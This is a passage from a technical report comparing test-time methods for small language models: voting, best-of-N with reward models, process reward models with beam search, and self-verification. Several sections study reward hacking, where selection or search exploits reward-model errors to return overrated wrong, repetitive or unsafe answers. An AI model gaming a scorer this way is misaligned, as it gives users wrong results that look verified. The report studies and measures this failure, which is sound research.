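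In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Most of the models were much larger than the small models this report covers. When models were wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, below the best model's 90.5 percent.

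Voting did better in Manrique and colleagues' study than their conclusion that it does not help suggests. The average model scored about 75 percent, and the vote beat 11 of the 15, so it would have been a good choice for someone who didn't know which model was best. But independent voters with these accuracies would have produced a correct majority at least 98 percent of the time. The shortfall reflects how often the models failed together, both because some questions were hard for nearly all of them and because they chose the same wrong option.

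At least one model was right on 98.4 percent of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take as a sign that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer them. That is very weak evidence on four-option questions, because 15 random guesses would include the right option 98.7 percent of the time.

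## Reward models when N is large

Best-of-N with a reward model scores each attempt separately, so it can return the right answer even when most attempts agree on a wrong one, which a majority vote can't do. But extra attempts can also lower its accuracy, because a new wrong answer with a higher score replaces a correct one already found. With an accept-or-reject verifier, false positives limit accuracy, but extra attempts never lower it.

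### Training an outcome reward model

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, set out an early recipe in the paper that introduced GSM8K:

1. They trained a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family on about 7,500 problems. This was the generator.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each of those problems. A solution counted as correct if its final answer was right.
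3. They trained a second model on the labelled solutions to estimate the probability that a solution is correct.

The generator was trained for only two passes over the problems, because its solutions became less varied after that. The verifier's training labels depended only on the final answer, so a solution with bad reasoning and a lucky answer counted as correct. With few training problems, using the verifier to select solutions gave no benefit, probably because it memorised the right answers instead of learning what correct reasoning looks like.

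For tasks without an answer key, developers can train on comparisons. A person or a stronger model picks the better of two answers, and training raises that answer's score, r₁, relative to the other's, r₂, by minimising

loss = log(1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

A reward model is trained mostly on ordinary answers. If a strange kind of answer appears once in a thousand attempts, the model has had little chance to learn about it, but a batch of 1,000 attempts will probably contain at least one.

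### Why the highest score is usually too high

A reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus some error. Suppose all N answers are equally good and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The answer with the highest score is then the one with the largest error, which averages 1.5 at N = 10, 2.5 at N = 100 and 3.2 at N = 1,000. The highest score therefore overestimates quality on average, even though each individual score is unbiased. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

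Overestimated scores lower accuracy when they belong to wrong answers. Suppose a model's attempts at a problem are of three kinds. Correct answers have probability p = 30 percent. Overrated wrong answers, which score higher than every correct one, have probability q = 0.1 percent. The remaining wrong answers score lower than every correct one. Best-of-N is right if the batch has no overrated answer and at least one correct answer, so

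accuracy(N) = (1 − q)^N − (1 − p − q)^N

The first term is the chance that the batch has no overrated answer. The second term removes the cases where the batch also has no correct answer. The last column of the table shows resampling with the same reward model and a threshold that rejects only the ordinary wrong answers.

| N | Coverage | Best-of-N accuracy | Resampling, up to N attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
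| 1 | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| 10 | 97.2% | 96.2% | 96.9% |
| 16 | 99.7% | 98.1% | 99.3% |
| 100 | 100.0% | 90.5% | 99.7% |
| 1,000 | 100.0% | 36.8% | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 100.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |

The reward model makes the same mistakes in both columns. Resampling usually stops at a correct answer before an overrated wrong answer appears, while best-of-N keeps sampling and returns the overrated answer if one appears. Best-of-N depends on the very start of the ROC curve described earlier, where this reward model accepts only wrong answers. But resampling needs a good threshold, and a threshold that works for one problem may reject every answer to another.

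The best N also differs between problems. If p is 1 percent instead of 30, accuracy peaks at 72 percent with about 240 attempts. At N = 16, accuracy on the harder problem is only 15 percent, and at N = 240, accuracy on the easier one has dropped to 79 percent.

### When the gain only slows

Accuracy doesn't have to fall. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work through a case in which quality and error are independent and both follow normal distributions. The expected quality of an answer with score s is then

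average quality + (s − average score) × V_q / (V_q + V_e)

where V_q and V_e are the variances of quality and error. A higher score always means higher expected quality, so a larger N always helps, but part of the apparent gain is error. If the two variances are equal, the returned answer is on average 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical one at N = 10, 1.8 at N = 100 and 2.3 at N = 1,000. A perfect reward model would give 1.5, 2.5 and 3.2.

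Normal errors are light-tailed, meaning that very large ones are extremely rare. Suppose instead that a glitch gives the top score to a random 0.1 percent of attempts, whether or not they are correct. In a large enough batch, the selected attempt is almost certainly one of these. On a problem with p = 30 percent, accuracy would climb at first and then fall back to 30 percent, the accuracy of a single attempt. In the earlier example, accuracy falls to zero because every top-scoring answer is wrong.

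These cases differ in the assumption about whether the chance of being correct keeps rising up to the highest scores. If it does, more attempts keep helping, but if it drops among those scores, accuracy eventually falls. Khalaf and colleagues derive a similar rule from the slope of true quality against score at the two ends of the score range.

They also state a theorem that true quality has at most one turning point as N grows, which would make the best N easy to find. The theorem is too broad. Suppose answers are wrong in the bottom half of the score range, correct from there to the 99th percentile, wrong from there to the 99.99th, and correct above that. Best-of-N accuracy is then about 92 percent at N = 8, 6 percent at N = 500 and 99 percent at N = 50,000, so it has two turning points. The theorem does hold if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it.

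### The decline in early experiments

With a 6-billion-parameter generator and a verifier of the same size, Cobbe and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then started to fall. They suggested that a larger search eventually finds wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly. Most of their experiments used 100 solutions, which gave most of the benefit. With 100 solutions, the 6-billion-parameter pair slightly outperformed a single answer from a fine-tuned model with 175 billion parameters.

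They improved on plain best-of-N by taking a majority vote among the top-scoring solutions. Voting worked best with the top 3 to 5 of 100 solutions, and with about the top 30 of 3,200. In the three-kind example at N = 1,000, the top 30 answers contain about one overrated answer and 29 correct ones, so the vote is almost always right, while best-of-N is right 37 percent of the time. The vote can still fail when many of the top-scoring solutions make the same mistake.

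In another of their experiments, a large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. This suggests that performance depends on the generator as well as the verifier, though size is only a rough guide to a verifier's quality.

Gao and colleagues measured the decline more systematically. Human ratings would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. They then trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of its comparisons, and used them to select answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter generator. The true quality gained by best-of-N followed

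gain = d(α − βd)

d = √(ln N − (N − 1)/N)

Here d² is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far selection has moved the answers from the generator's usual ones. The constant α describes the early benefit and β the later harm, so the gain peaks when d = α / (2β). Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 attempts, then tested its predictions with up to 60,000.

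In the formula, the gain declines gradually after its peak because d grows very slowly with N. If the gain peaks at N = 100, it is 86 percent of its peak at N = 10, 92 percent at N = 1,000 and 74 percent at N = 10,000. It would reach zero at about 5 million attempts. The gain can fall much more steeply on a few prompts than it does on average.

Larger reward models had a smaller β and selected better answers overall. The generator's size had less effect on the decline. A 6-billion-parameter generator gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its quality peaked at almost the same N. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may give high scores to extremely long answers that are no better.

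Reward models also need more data before a larger N is useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias ran a similar experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (September 2026). They used Qwen3-4B as the generator, reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the ground truth. They trained the smaller reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and tested N up to 8,192. The highest gain at any N grew roughly as √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

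For the smallest reward model, ln M fits about as well as its square root, so the exact curve is uncertain. The slow growth isn't in doubt, since straight-line growth in M fits badly for every size. In an idealised model, Aouad and colleagues also prove that

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min(d², ln(1 + 2ρM)))

where σ is the spread of true quality and ρ is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once d² passes the second term, a larger N cannot raise this limit, however the program uses the scores. Only more comparisons can.

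### Limiting the influence of rare answers

A low average error does not make a reward model safe for a large N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove a bound that explains why. For answers that are simply right or wrong, with scores between 0 and 1 and N of at least 1/p, their bound becomes

chance of a wrong answer ≤ constant × (e^(−pN) + ε√N)

where ε² is the average squared error of the scores on the generator's ordinary answers. The first term shrinks as the batch becomes more likely to contain a correct answer. The second grows as the batch becomes more likely to contain a badly overrated one. In the three-kind example, suppose overrated answers score 1, correct ones just under 1 and the rest 0. Then ε² is only about 0.001, so the reward model looks excellent on a random sample of answers. Yet ε√N reaches 1 at N = 1,000, where the bound no longer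 guarantees anything.

Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, uses the batch to calculate a cutoff score, then returns an attempt with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. This limits how much selection can multiply any answer's original probability, so a very rare answer stays unlikely even when N is very large. A setting called β controls the limit. With a suitable β, the method would return an overrated answer in the three-kind example only about 0.3 percent of the time, much like resampling.

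Huang and colleagues tested both methods with N = 8,192 on Phi-3-Mini, Microsoft's 3.8-billion-parameter model. The table shows each method's percentage change in accuracy compared with a single attempt, with best-of-N first and InferenceTimePessimism second. The MMLU questions covered mathematics and chemistry.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4B | −5.6 / +0.9 | −5.6 / −0.7 | +3.3 / +3.4 |
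| Gemma-RM, 2B | +4.1 / +5.6 | +7.6 / +14.3 | +15.4 / +18.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3B | +12.1 / +12.0 | +25.4 / +24.5 | +41.7 / +41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7B | +13.1 / +12.4 | +16.2 / +21.1 | +21.7 / +26.7 |

Best-of-N did worse than a single attempt only with the weakest reward model, and the loss on MMLU is barely larger than its margin of error. InferenceTimePessimism removed most of that harm, but many of the other differences between the methods are too small to be significant. The comparison also favours InferenceTimePessimism, because Huang and colleagues chose the best β for it but not the best N for best-of-N. Changing the reward model made a much larger difference than changing the method. On MATH, the 3-billion-parameter reward model produced nearly twice the gain of the 7-billion-parameter one.

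Khalaf and colleagues studied a simpler method called soft best-of-N, which returns attempt i with probability proportional to exp(λs_i), where s_i is the attempt's score. At λ = 0 every attempt is equally likely, and a very large λ gives ordinary best-of-N. On the five coat attempts from the first section, soft best-of-N with λ = 10 returns the correct 75 about 36 percent of the time and the overrated 80 about 54 percent, while ordinary best-of-N always returns 80.

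Choosing λ requires some knowledge of true quality. HedgeTune uses a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and true scores, which might come from a judge that is impractical to run on every attempt. It increases λ, which favours higher-scoring answers more strongly, until true quality stops improving. The same method can choose N for best-of-N.

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt with Pythia-1.4B and reversed the relationship between score and quality for the top 5 percent. From about N = 50, soft best-of-N with a well-chosen λ gave about 10 percent higher quality than best-of-N. They also trained reward models with 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. When quality rose and then fell as N grew, tuned soft best-of-N kept it at its peak. This protects against setting N too high, but someone who already knew the best N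 would gain little.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, lower the score of an individual answer if it looks unusual. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of an answer, using typical answers from the generator. The network predicts familiar answers well and strange ones badly, so its prediction error serves as a measure of strangeness. The method, called caution, selects the answer with the highest value of

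score − λ × prediction error

The experiments used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the generator and OASST as the reward model, with N up to 512. The network was trained only on GSM8K problems. The table shows percent accuracy at the best N, then at N = 512.

| Selection | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
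| Penalty only | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty raised peak accuracy by 3.3 points and accuracy at N = 512 by 9.6 points. The paper's headline gains of 4.2 and 15.5 percent are relative, and the 15.5 percent figure compares the new method's peak accuracy with the reward model's accuracy at N = 512.

Choosing the most typical answer, using the penalty alone, beat using the reward model alone on all three benchmarks, so the reward model ranked these answers poorly. Making the network predict more accurately did not help, perhaps because it then predicted unusual answers well too.

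Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt asked for the final answer in a particular form, and in the paper's example the penalised answer was wrong and not in that form, while the preferred answer was right on both counts. The MATH-500 scores are also suspiciously low. In the log that Bay and Yearick analysed, the smaller Llama-3.2-1B was right in about 27 percent of single attempts on that benchmark. If correct answers in an unexpected form were marked wrong, a penalty that favours the usual form would raise the score even if it didn't select more correct answers.

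### Whether the decline appears at ordinary N

Most of the experiments on small models described so far used between 8 and 100 attempts per problem. At that scale, a reward model suited to the task is more likely to stop helping than to do harm. Cobbe and colleagues saw no decline until after 400 attempts, and in Brown and colleagues' MATH experiment best-of-N levelled off but did not decline. Even at N = 8,192, three of the four reward models that Huang and colleagues tested still gave better results than a single attempt on every benchmark.

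The risk is greater with a weak reward model or an unfamiliar task. With the OASST reward model, accuracy on GSM8K had fallen almost 8 points from its peak by N = 512. Accuracy on BigBench-Hard collapsed, although formatting may have contributed. Anyone using such a reward model should check accuracy at the planned N on problems with known answers.

An average can still hide problems on which the decline starts early. Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) found this in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, which used deliberately flawed verifiers with a model that controls a simulated robot arm. Across 60 tasks, raising N from 1 to 75 increased the share of attempts that finished the task safely from 43.8 to 47.0 percent. On one task, handing over a can of soda, raising N from 5 to 75 cut that share from 50 to 10 percent. The size of this drop is uncertain because the task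 had only ten trials at each N and Khattar and colleagues selected it because it showed the effect.

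## Tree search guided by step scores

Tree search needs a verifier that can score unfinished answers. Lean can confirm that each tactic is legal, but no such checker exists for reasoning in ordinary language. Tree search on most problems therefore depends on a process reward model (PRM).

### How a PRM learns to score steps

In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) trained PRMs on labels from people, who marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH problems, all written by a model based on GPT-4. When choosing solutions to label, they favoured wrong ones that their current PRM rated highly, and they trained on labels only up to the first mistake. Given up to 1,860 solutions per problem, their best PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2 percent of 500 test problems. Its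 lead over an outcome reward model and majority voting grew with the number of solutions. These results come from best-of-N selection, so they are evidence for step labels but not for tree search.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the people with the automatic labelling mentioned earlier. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote eight continuations, or rollouts, from each step, and a single success earned the step a good label. If one rollout succeeds with probability v, then

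chance of a good label = 1 − (1 − v)^8

If the model still reaches the right answer from a wrong step 10 percent of the time, that step gets a good label 57 percent of the time. A correct step in a problem so hard that only 5 percent of rollouts succeed gets a bad label 66 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues also describe a softer label, the share of rollouts that succeed, which estimates v directly. Both labels depend on how likely one particular model is to succeed from the step, which is different from whether the step is correct. They are useful for search if the generator has similar abilities to the model that produced the rollouts.

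Automatic labels contain errors. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) uses a PRM to guide the writing of software tests. Its researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and corrected 46, about 10 percent. *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a PRM for questions that require looking things up, takes its labels from a 32-billion-parameter language model. A stronger model agreed with the labels on final answers (a kappa of 0.82, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect) but hardly at all on intermediate reasoning steps (0.12), which made up only a tenth of the audited steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that when a model acts as an agent, it is often unclear what makes a single action correct.

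Some developers therefore combine sources of labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses both rollouts and a language model as judge, and *LeanPRM* (2026) uses labels grounded in Lean to train a verifier that reads proofs in ordinary language.

### From step scores to one score

To compare whole solutions, the program has to combine each solution's step scores into one score. For example, solution A might have step scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 0.9, while solution B has 0.7 for all three.

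| Rule | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Product of the scores | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Lowest score | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Average score | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Last score | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Lightman and colleagues used the product of the step scores, which is the probability that every step is correct if each score is the probability that its step is correct. The product favours short solutions, since ten steps at 0.95 score lower than three at 0.85. Wang and colleagues used the lowest score. Snell and colleagues found that the last score worked best, as did Hugging Face's *Scaling test-time compute with open models*, a 2024 report with published code. This result makes sense for a PRM trained on rollouts, because its last score already estimates the chance of success given everything written so far.

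### Beam search on the coat problem

Beam search is the simplest common form of tree search. In these experiments, a "width" of 4 means that the generator writes four continuations of each partial answer that the program keeps. With a budget of N, the search works as follows:

1. The generator writes N first steps.
2. The PRM scores each one.
3. The program keeps the N/4 with the highest scores and discards the rest.
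4. The generator writes four different next steps for each partial answer that remains, which makes N again.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the answers are complete, then chooses one.

The table shows four possible first steps for the coat that costs 60 dollars after a 20 percent discount, with made-up scores.

| First step | Score | Likely final answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent of 60 is 12 | 0.64 | 72 |
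| 60 is 80 percent of the old price | 0.61 | 75 |
| Let x be the old price, so 0.8x = 60 | 0.58 | 75 |
| 20 percent off 60 leaves 48 | 0.15 | 48 |

With N = 4, the program keeps only the first step. A PRM can easily give this step a high score by mistake because its arithmetic is correct, but it leads away from the solution. The generator might then continue with "60 + 12 = 72" three times and "60 − 12 = 48" once. Half of the original steps led to 75, but now every answer is wrong, so even a perfect verifier at the end would have no correct answer to return.

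Best-of-N would finish all four attempts and get 72, 75, 75 and 48. The PRM might still overrate 72, and the program would return it. But both correct answers would remain in the batch, where a majority vote or a direct check could find them. A scoring error in best-of-N affects only the final choice, but in beam search it also affects which answers the model generates.

Duplicate steps limit the benefit of a larger budget. With N = 16, the program keeps four partial answers, but all four could be copies of "20 percent of 60 is 12" if the generator wrote that step several times. Hugging Face found that its own search trees could collapse in this way onto a single high-scoring step.

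A rough calculation shows how much tree search can gain from accurate step scores. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, and the generator gets each step right 80 percent of the time and never recovers from a mistake. A single attempt succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at least one of four attempts succeeds 37 percent of the time. Beam search with N = 4 and a perfect PRM succeeds 98 percent of the time, because only one of the four candidates at each step has to be correct.

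Now suppose the PRM causes the program to discard every correct path in a share e of the selections. Over T selections,

chance of success ≤ (1 − e)^T

With e = 5 percent and T = 10, the limit is 60 percent, and a larger budget can raise it only by reducing e. By comparison, 32 independent attempts include at least one correct answer 97 percent of the time. So with the same PRM, beam search can be far ahead of independent attempts at a small budget and fall far behind as the budget grows. The 97 percent figure is coverage, though, and independent attempts still need a verifier to pick out the correct answer.

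### The case for tree search

Snell and colleagues and Hugging Face both reported gains from beam search in 2024. In 2025, *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues) extended the comparison to many more models, and *rStar-Math* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues) combined search with training. The table summarises their designs. AIME 2024 is the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination.

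| Experiment | Generator | Verifier | Benchmark | Largest budget | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | PaLM 2-S* | PRM trained on the generator's own rollouts | MATH-500 | 256 | Best-of-N with the same PRM |
| Hugging Face | Llama 3.2 1B and 3B | 8B PRM from RLHFlow | MATH-500 | 256 | Best-of-N, voting and larger Llama models |
| Liu and colleagues | Models from 0.5B to 72B | Seven PRMs from 1.5B to 72B | MATH-500, AIME 2024 | 512 | Voting and single attempts by larger models |
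| Guan and colleagues | Retrained models from 1.5B to 7B | Small preference model for steps | MATH, AIME 2024 | 64 | The original models and OpenAI's o1-preview |

Snell and colleagues found that beam search was much more accurate than best-of-N at small budgets, but often slightly less accurate at large ones. They divided the problems into five equal groups by how often the generator solved them. On the two easiest groups, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew. On the next two it consistently beat best-of-N, and on the hardest group no method made much progress. Some of the highly scored solutions ended in repetitive steps that added nothing, and others were only one or two steps long, which suggests that the search was exploiting errors in the PRM.

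Choosing the method by problem difficulty nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-N with 64 attempts while using only 16. But Snell and colleagues did not count the compute used to estimate difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts at each problem.

Hugging Face's results with Llama 3.2 1B were more favourable. Beam search with N = 4 was as accurate as best-of-N with N = 16, and with N = 16 it matched best-of-N with N = 256. With beam search at N = 32, the 1B model matched Llama 3.1 8B, reaching almost 55 percent on MATH-500. On the easiest problems, though, beam search did worse than best-of-N and sometimes worse than a majority vote.

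Llama 3.2 3B outperformed Llama 3.1 70B when Hugging Face used the best method for each compute budget and level of difficulty. Hugging Face's measure of difficulty requires the answer key, so a deployed system could not make the same choices. The PRM also had 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as either small generator.

Liu and colleagues reported the result in their title with Llama 3.2 1B and a budget of 512. The small model scored 72.2 percent on MATH-500, four problems out of 500 ahead of the 71.4 percent that Llama 3.1 405B scored with one attempt. On AIME 2024, the small model scored 10.0 percent and the large one 23.3 percent. Llama 3.2 3B beat the 405B model on both benchmarks, with 75.6 percent on MATH-500 and 30.0 percent on AIME, although its AIME lead was only two problems.

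The next table gives percent accuracy on MATH-500 for four of their generators. The last column shows accuracy with the best combination of PRM and method. For the largest model, the best method was best-of-N.

| Generator | One attempt | Majority vote | Best method with a PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26.0 | 39.0 | 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 31.6 | 47.2 | 76.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 76.8 | 83.6 | 91.0 |
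| Qwen2.5 72B | 83.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

The weakest generators gained most. Qwen2.5 7B needed a 72-billion-parameter PRM to reach 91.0 percent, and scored 88.0 percent with a 7-billion-parameter one. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1 scored 92.4 percent in one attempt without any PRM. On AIME it scored 63.3 percent, against 36.7 percent for Qwen2.5 7B with search. By the time this comparison appeared, better training was already producing higher scores than search with an ordinary small model.

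In *rStar-Math*, Guan and colleagues used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores many continuations and updates its estimate of each step from how they turn out. They used the search's solutions to 747,000 problems to train both the generator and a "process preference model", which learns which steps are better than others and so avoids the need for an exact score for each. After four rounds of search and training, accuracy on MATH rose from 58.8 to 90.0 percent for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and from 41.4 to 86.4 percent for the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi3-mini. *rStar-Math* reports 85.5 percent for o1-preview.

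Much of that gain came from training. Liu and colleagues report that the retrained 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.4 percent on MATH-500 without search. If the two test setups are comparable, training added about 20 points and search about 12. The same model scored 26.7 percent on AIME without search and 53.3 percent with it, but the second figure represents an average of 8 out of 15 problems solved.

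### Where repeated sampling overtakes search

In *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, Yu, Li and Wang (2025) tested beam search with two 7-billion-parameter generators, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and two kinds of verifier. One was a PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data. The other was an outcome value model, trained on the generator's own attempts to estimate the chance that a partial solution would end in the right answer. At every step, the generator wrote eight candidates for each finished solution the search would produce.

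On GSM8K, PRM-guided search with one finished solution beat a single attempt by more than 20 points. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind repeated sampling, and at 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On MATH, search guided by the value model lost its lead at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32, where PRM-guided search trailed by nearly 30.

These figures measure coverage, so they don't show which method would return more correct answers to a user. The comparison also favors search, which generated eight candidates per step, so each finished solution took about as much computation as eight ordinary attempts. This makes search's early lead look larger than it was and its later deficit look smaller.

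Yu and colleagues traced the failures by finishing each partial solution several times and calling it valid if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 percent of the failed searches with the value model, the program had valid partial solutions at some step and discarded them all. In the rest, the generator failed to produce a valid one. A lucky continuation can make a bad step look valid, so the true figure may be somewhat lower than 77 to 89 percent.

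Chen, White and colleagues (2024) asked in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?* how accurate a verifier must be before tree search is worthwhile. They used CodeLlama-13B, which is slightly larger than a small model, to write database queries and to answer GSM8K math problems with short programs. To simulate verifiers of different quality, they took a score based on the correct answer and randomly reversed it a set share of the time.

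Tree search did worse than best-of-N when at least 20 percent of scores were reversed. When only 10 percent were reversed, its accuracy rose sharply and it overtook best-of-N. With a perfect verifier, tree search answered 76.2 percent of queries correctly on the Spider database benchmark, compared with 71.0 percent for best-of-N.

None of the real verifiers tested made tree search significantly better than best-of-N. The best one for Spider was a CodeLlama-13B model trained to judge queries, which also received the results of running them as input. Given one correct and one wrong query, it scored the correct one higher 88.5 percent of the time. With this verifier, best-of-N scored 70.3 percent and tree search 67.5 percent, although tree search took at least ten times as long.

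The 90 percent threshold is specific to this design. The simulated errors were random, while a real PRM tends to repeat its mistakes on similar steps. The search also completed each partial program before scoring it, so the experiment did not test scores for unfinished programs. The threshold measures the share of scores left unreversed, which differs from a real verifier's accuracy at comparing pairs. A PRM that ranks 90 percent of pairs correctly may therefore still be too weak, or a less accurate one may be good enough.

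### Budget, difficulty and the fit of the PRM

Both the favourable and unfavourable results show that tree search helps at small budgets, where good early choices keep the generator from finishing hopeless attempts. The results differ more at large budgets. Hugging Face still found that beam search beat best-of-N there, but its 1-billion-parameter generator was weak enough that many problems remained hard for it.

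Difficulty depends on the generator as well as the problem. For generators below 7 billion parameters, Liu and colleagues found that best-of-N worked better on easy problems and beam search worked better on harder ones. For a 72-billion-parameter generator, best-of-N was best at every difficulty level. A strong generator makes fewer mistakes for a PRM to catch, so filtering its steps helps less.

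Yu and colleagues found that, at 32 solutions, search generally lost more coverage on harder problems, which seems to contradict this. With the value model, DeepSeekMath's coverage fell by 3 points on the easiest level of MATH and by 24 on the hardest. But a search can lower coverage and still return more correct answers. Independent attempts occasionally solve a hard problem, but a weak final verifier may not recognise the solution. Beam search may miss those rare solutions while producing more correct answers on problems of medium difficulty, where a vote can then find them. With a sound final checker, lower coverage directly reduces the number of problems solved.

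The fit between PRM and generator also matters. Snell and colleagues first tried a PRM trained on PRM800K, whose solutions came from a GPT-4 model, and found that even best-of-N with PaLM 2 easily exploited the PRM's errors. In Liu and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.1 8B did worse with search than with a majority vote when the PRM was *Math-Shepherd*'s or one of RLHFlow's two. One of those PRMs had worked well for Hugging Face with smaller Llama models, so success with one generator is weak evidence about another, even in the same family.

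Training a verifier on the generator's own outputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for effective search. PRMs from Skywork and Qwen considerably improved search with Llama 3.1 8B, although they were trained on other models' solutions. Yu and colleagues trained their value models on attempts by the same generator they used in the search, but search still fell behind. Label quality probably matters too. Liu and colleagues credit the Qwen PRMs' reliability partly to a judge model that removed wrong steps labeled as good, while Yu and colleagues found noise and missing labels in the *Math-Shepherd* data.

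A PRM can also change how much computation a search uses at the same nominal budget. With the same generator and N, search with one RLHFlow PRM generated nearly twice as many tokens as search with the other. The PRM that led to more tokens was trained on longer solutions, averaging 333 tokens instead of 237, which may have taught it to prefer long steps.

### Keeping more paths alive

A search program can reduce the risk of discarding every good path by relying less on the exact ranking. Hugging Face split the search into N/4 separate trees so that an overrated step could displace better ones only in its own tree. This variant, diverse verifier tree search, did better than ordinary beam search at large budgets but worse at small ones.

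Yu and colleagues instead selected paths at random, favoring those with higher scores. At one setting, this raised the share of selections that kept a valid path by 2 points on GSM8K and 5 on MATH. The gain was 12 points on MATH problems of a difficulty level left out of training. They measured only individual selections, so the effect on final answers is unknown. Red Hat Research Quarterly (2026) describes a related approach called particle filtering, which treats PRM scores as uncertain evidence and so doesn't always discard the lowest-scoring paths.

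Another option is to look further ahead before discarding partial solutions. When Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution once and scored the result, selection improved by 2 to 6 points. But generating the extra text uses part of the computation available for the search. Snell and colleagues tested a similar method that looked up to three steps ahead, and it generally did worse than both plain beam search and best-of-N at equal computation.

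## Small models judging their own answers

Self-verification needs neither a trained reward model nor an outside checker. People expect it to work because checking an answer often seems easier than finding one.

### Where checking is easier

Solving x³ − 4x² − 7x + 10 = 0 takes some skill, but checking the root x = 5 takes only arithmetic, since 125 − 100 − 35 + 10 = 0. The check also uses none of the steps in the derivation, so a mistake in those steps can't carry over into it.

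*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends this argument to reasoning in general. It treats a solution as a path through a network of intermediate conclusions. A solver has to find the whole path, while a judge only has to check that each step follows from the earlier ones.

Judging a long argument step by step is still demanding. Suppose a judge assesses each step correctly 98 percent of the time and rejects any argument with a step that looks wrong. If its mistakes are independent, it accepts a valid 50-step argument only 36 percent of the time. A more lenient judge would accept more valid arguments, but it would also be more likely to miss a single false step in an invalid one.

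Factual answers give a model even less to check. A model that hasn't learned the year of a treaty can't work it out, so it can only judge a proposed year by its plausibility. It will probably judge its own wrong answer to be plausible, because it generated that answer.

### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how much a model gains from judging itself. Their generation-verification gap is

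gap = accuracy of the answers the judge keeps − accuracy of all the answers

The generation-verification gap measures a gain, unlike the similarly named selection gap, which measures a loss. Each model generated 128 answers per problem and judged each answer once. Song and colleagues also calculated a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the largest gain possible on that problem.

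The table shows results for the Qwen-2 family on GSM8K, 4-by-4 Sudoku puzzles and trivia questions. Accuracy is in percent and gaps are in percentage points. The models reasoned before judging GSM8K and Sudoku answers. For trivia, the score was the probability of the word "Correct".

| Parameters | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K gap | Sudoku accuracy | Sudoku gap | Trivia accuracy | Trivia gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
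| 0.5B | 26.2 | +0.6 | 0.7 | −0.1 | 6.5 | −0.1 |
| 1.5B | 48.8 | +2.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 13.9 | 0.0 |
| 7B | 76.4 | +2.0 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 29.1 | +0.8 |
| 72B | 81.7 | +2.1 | 8.8 | +17.0 | 41.5 | +0.3 |

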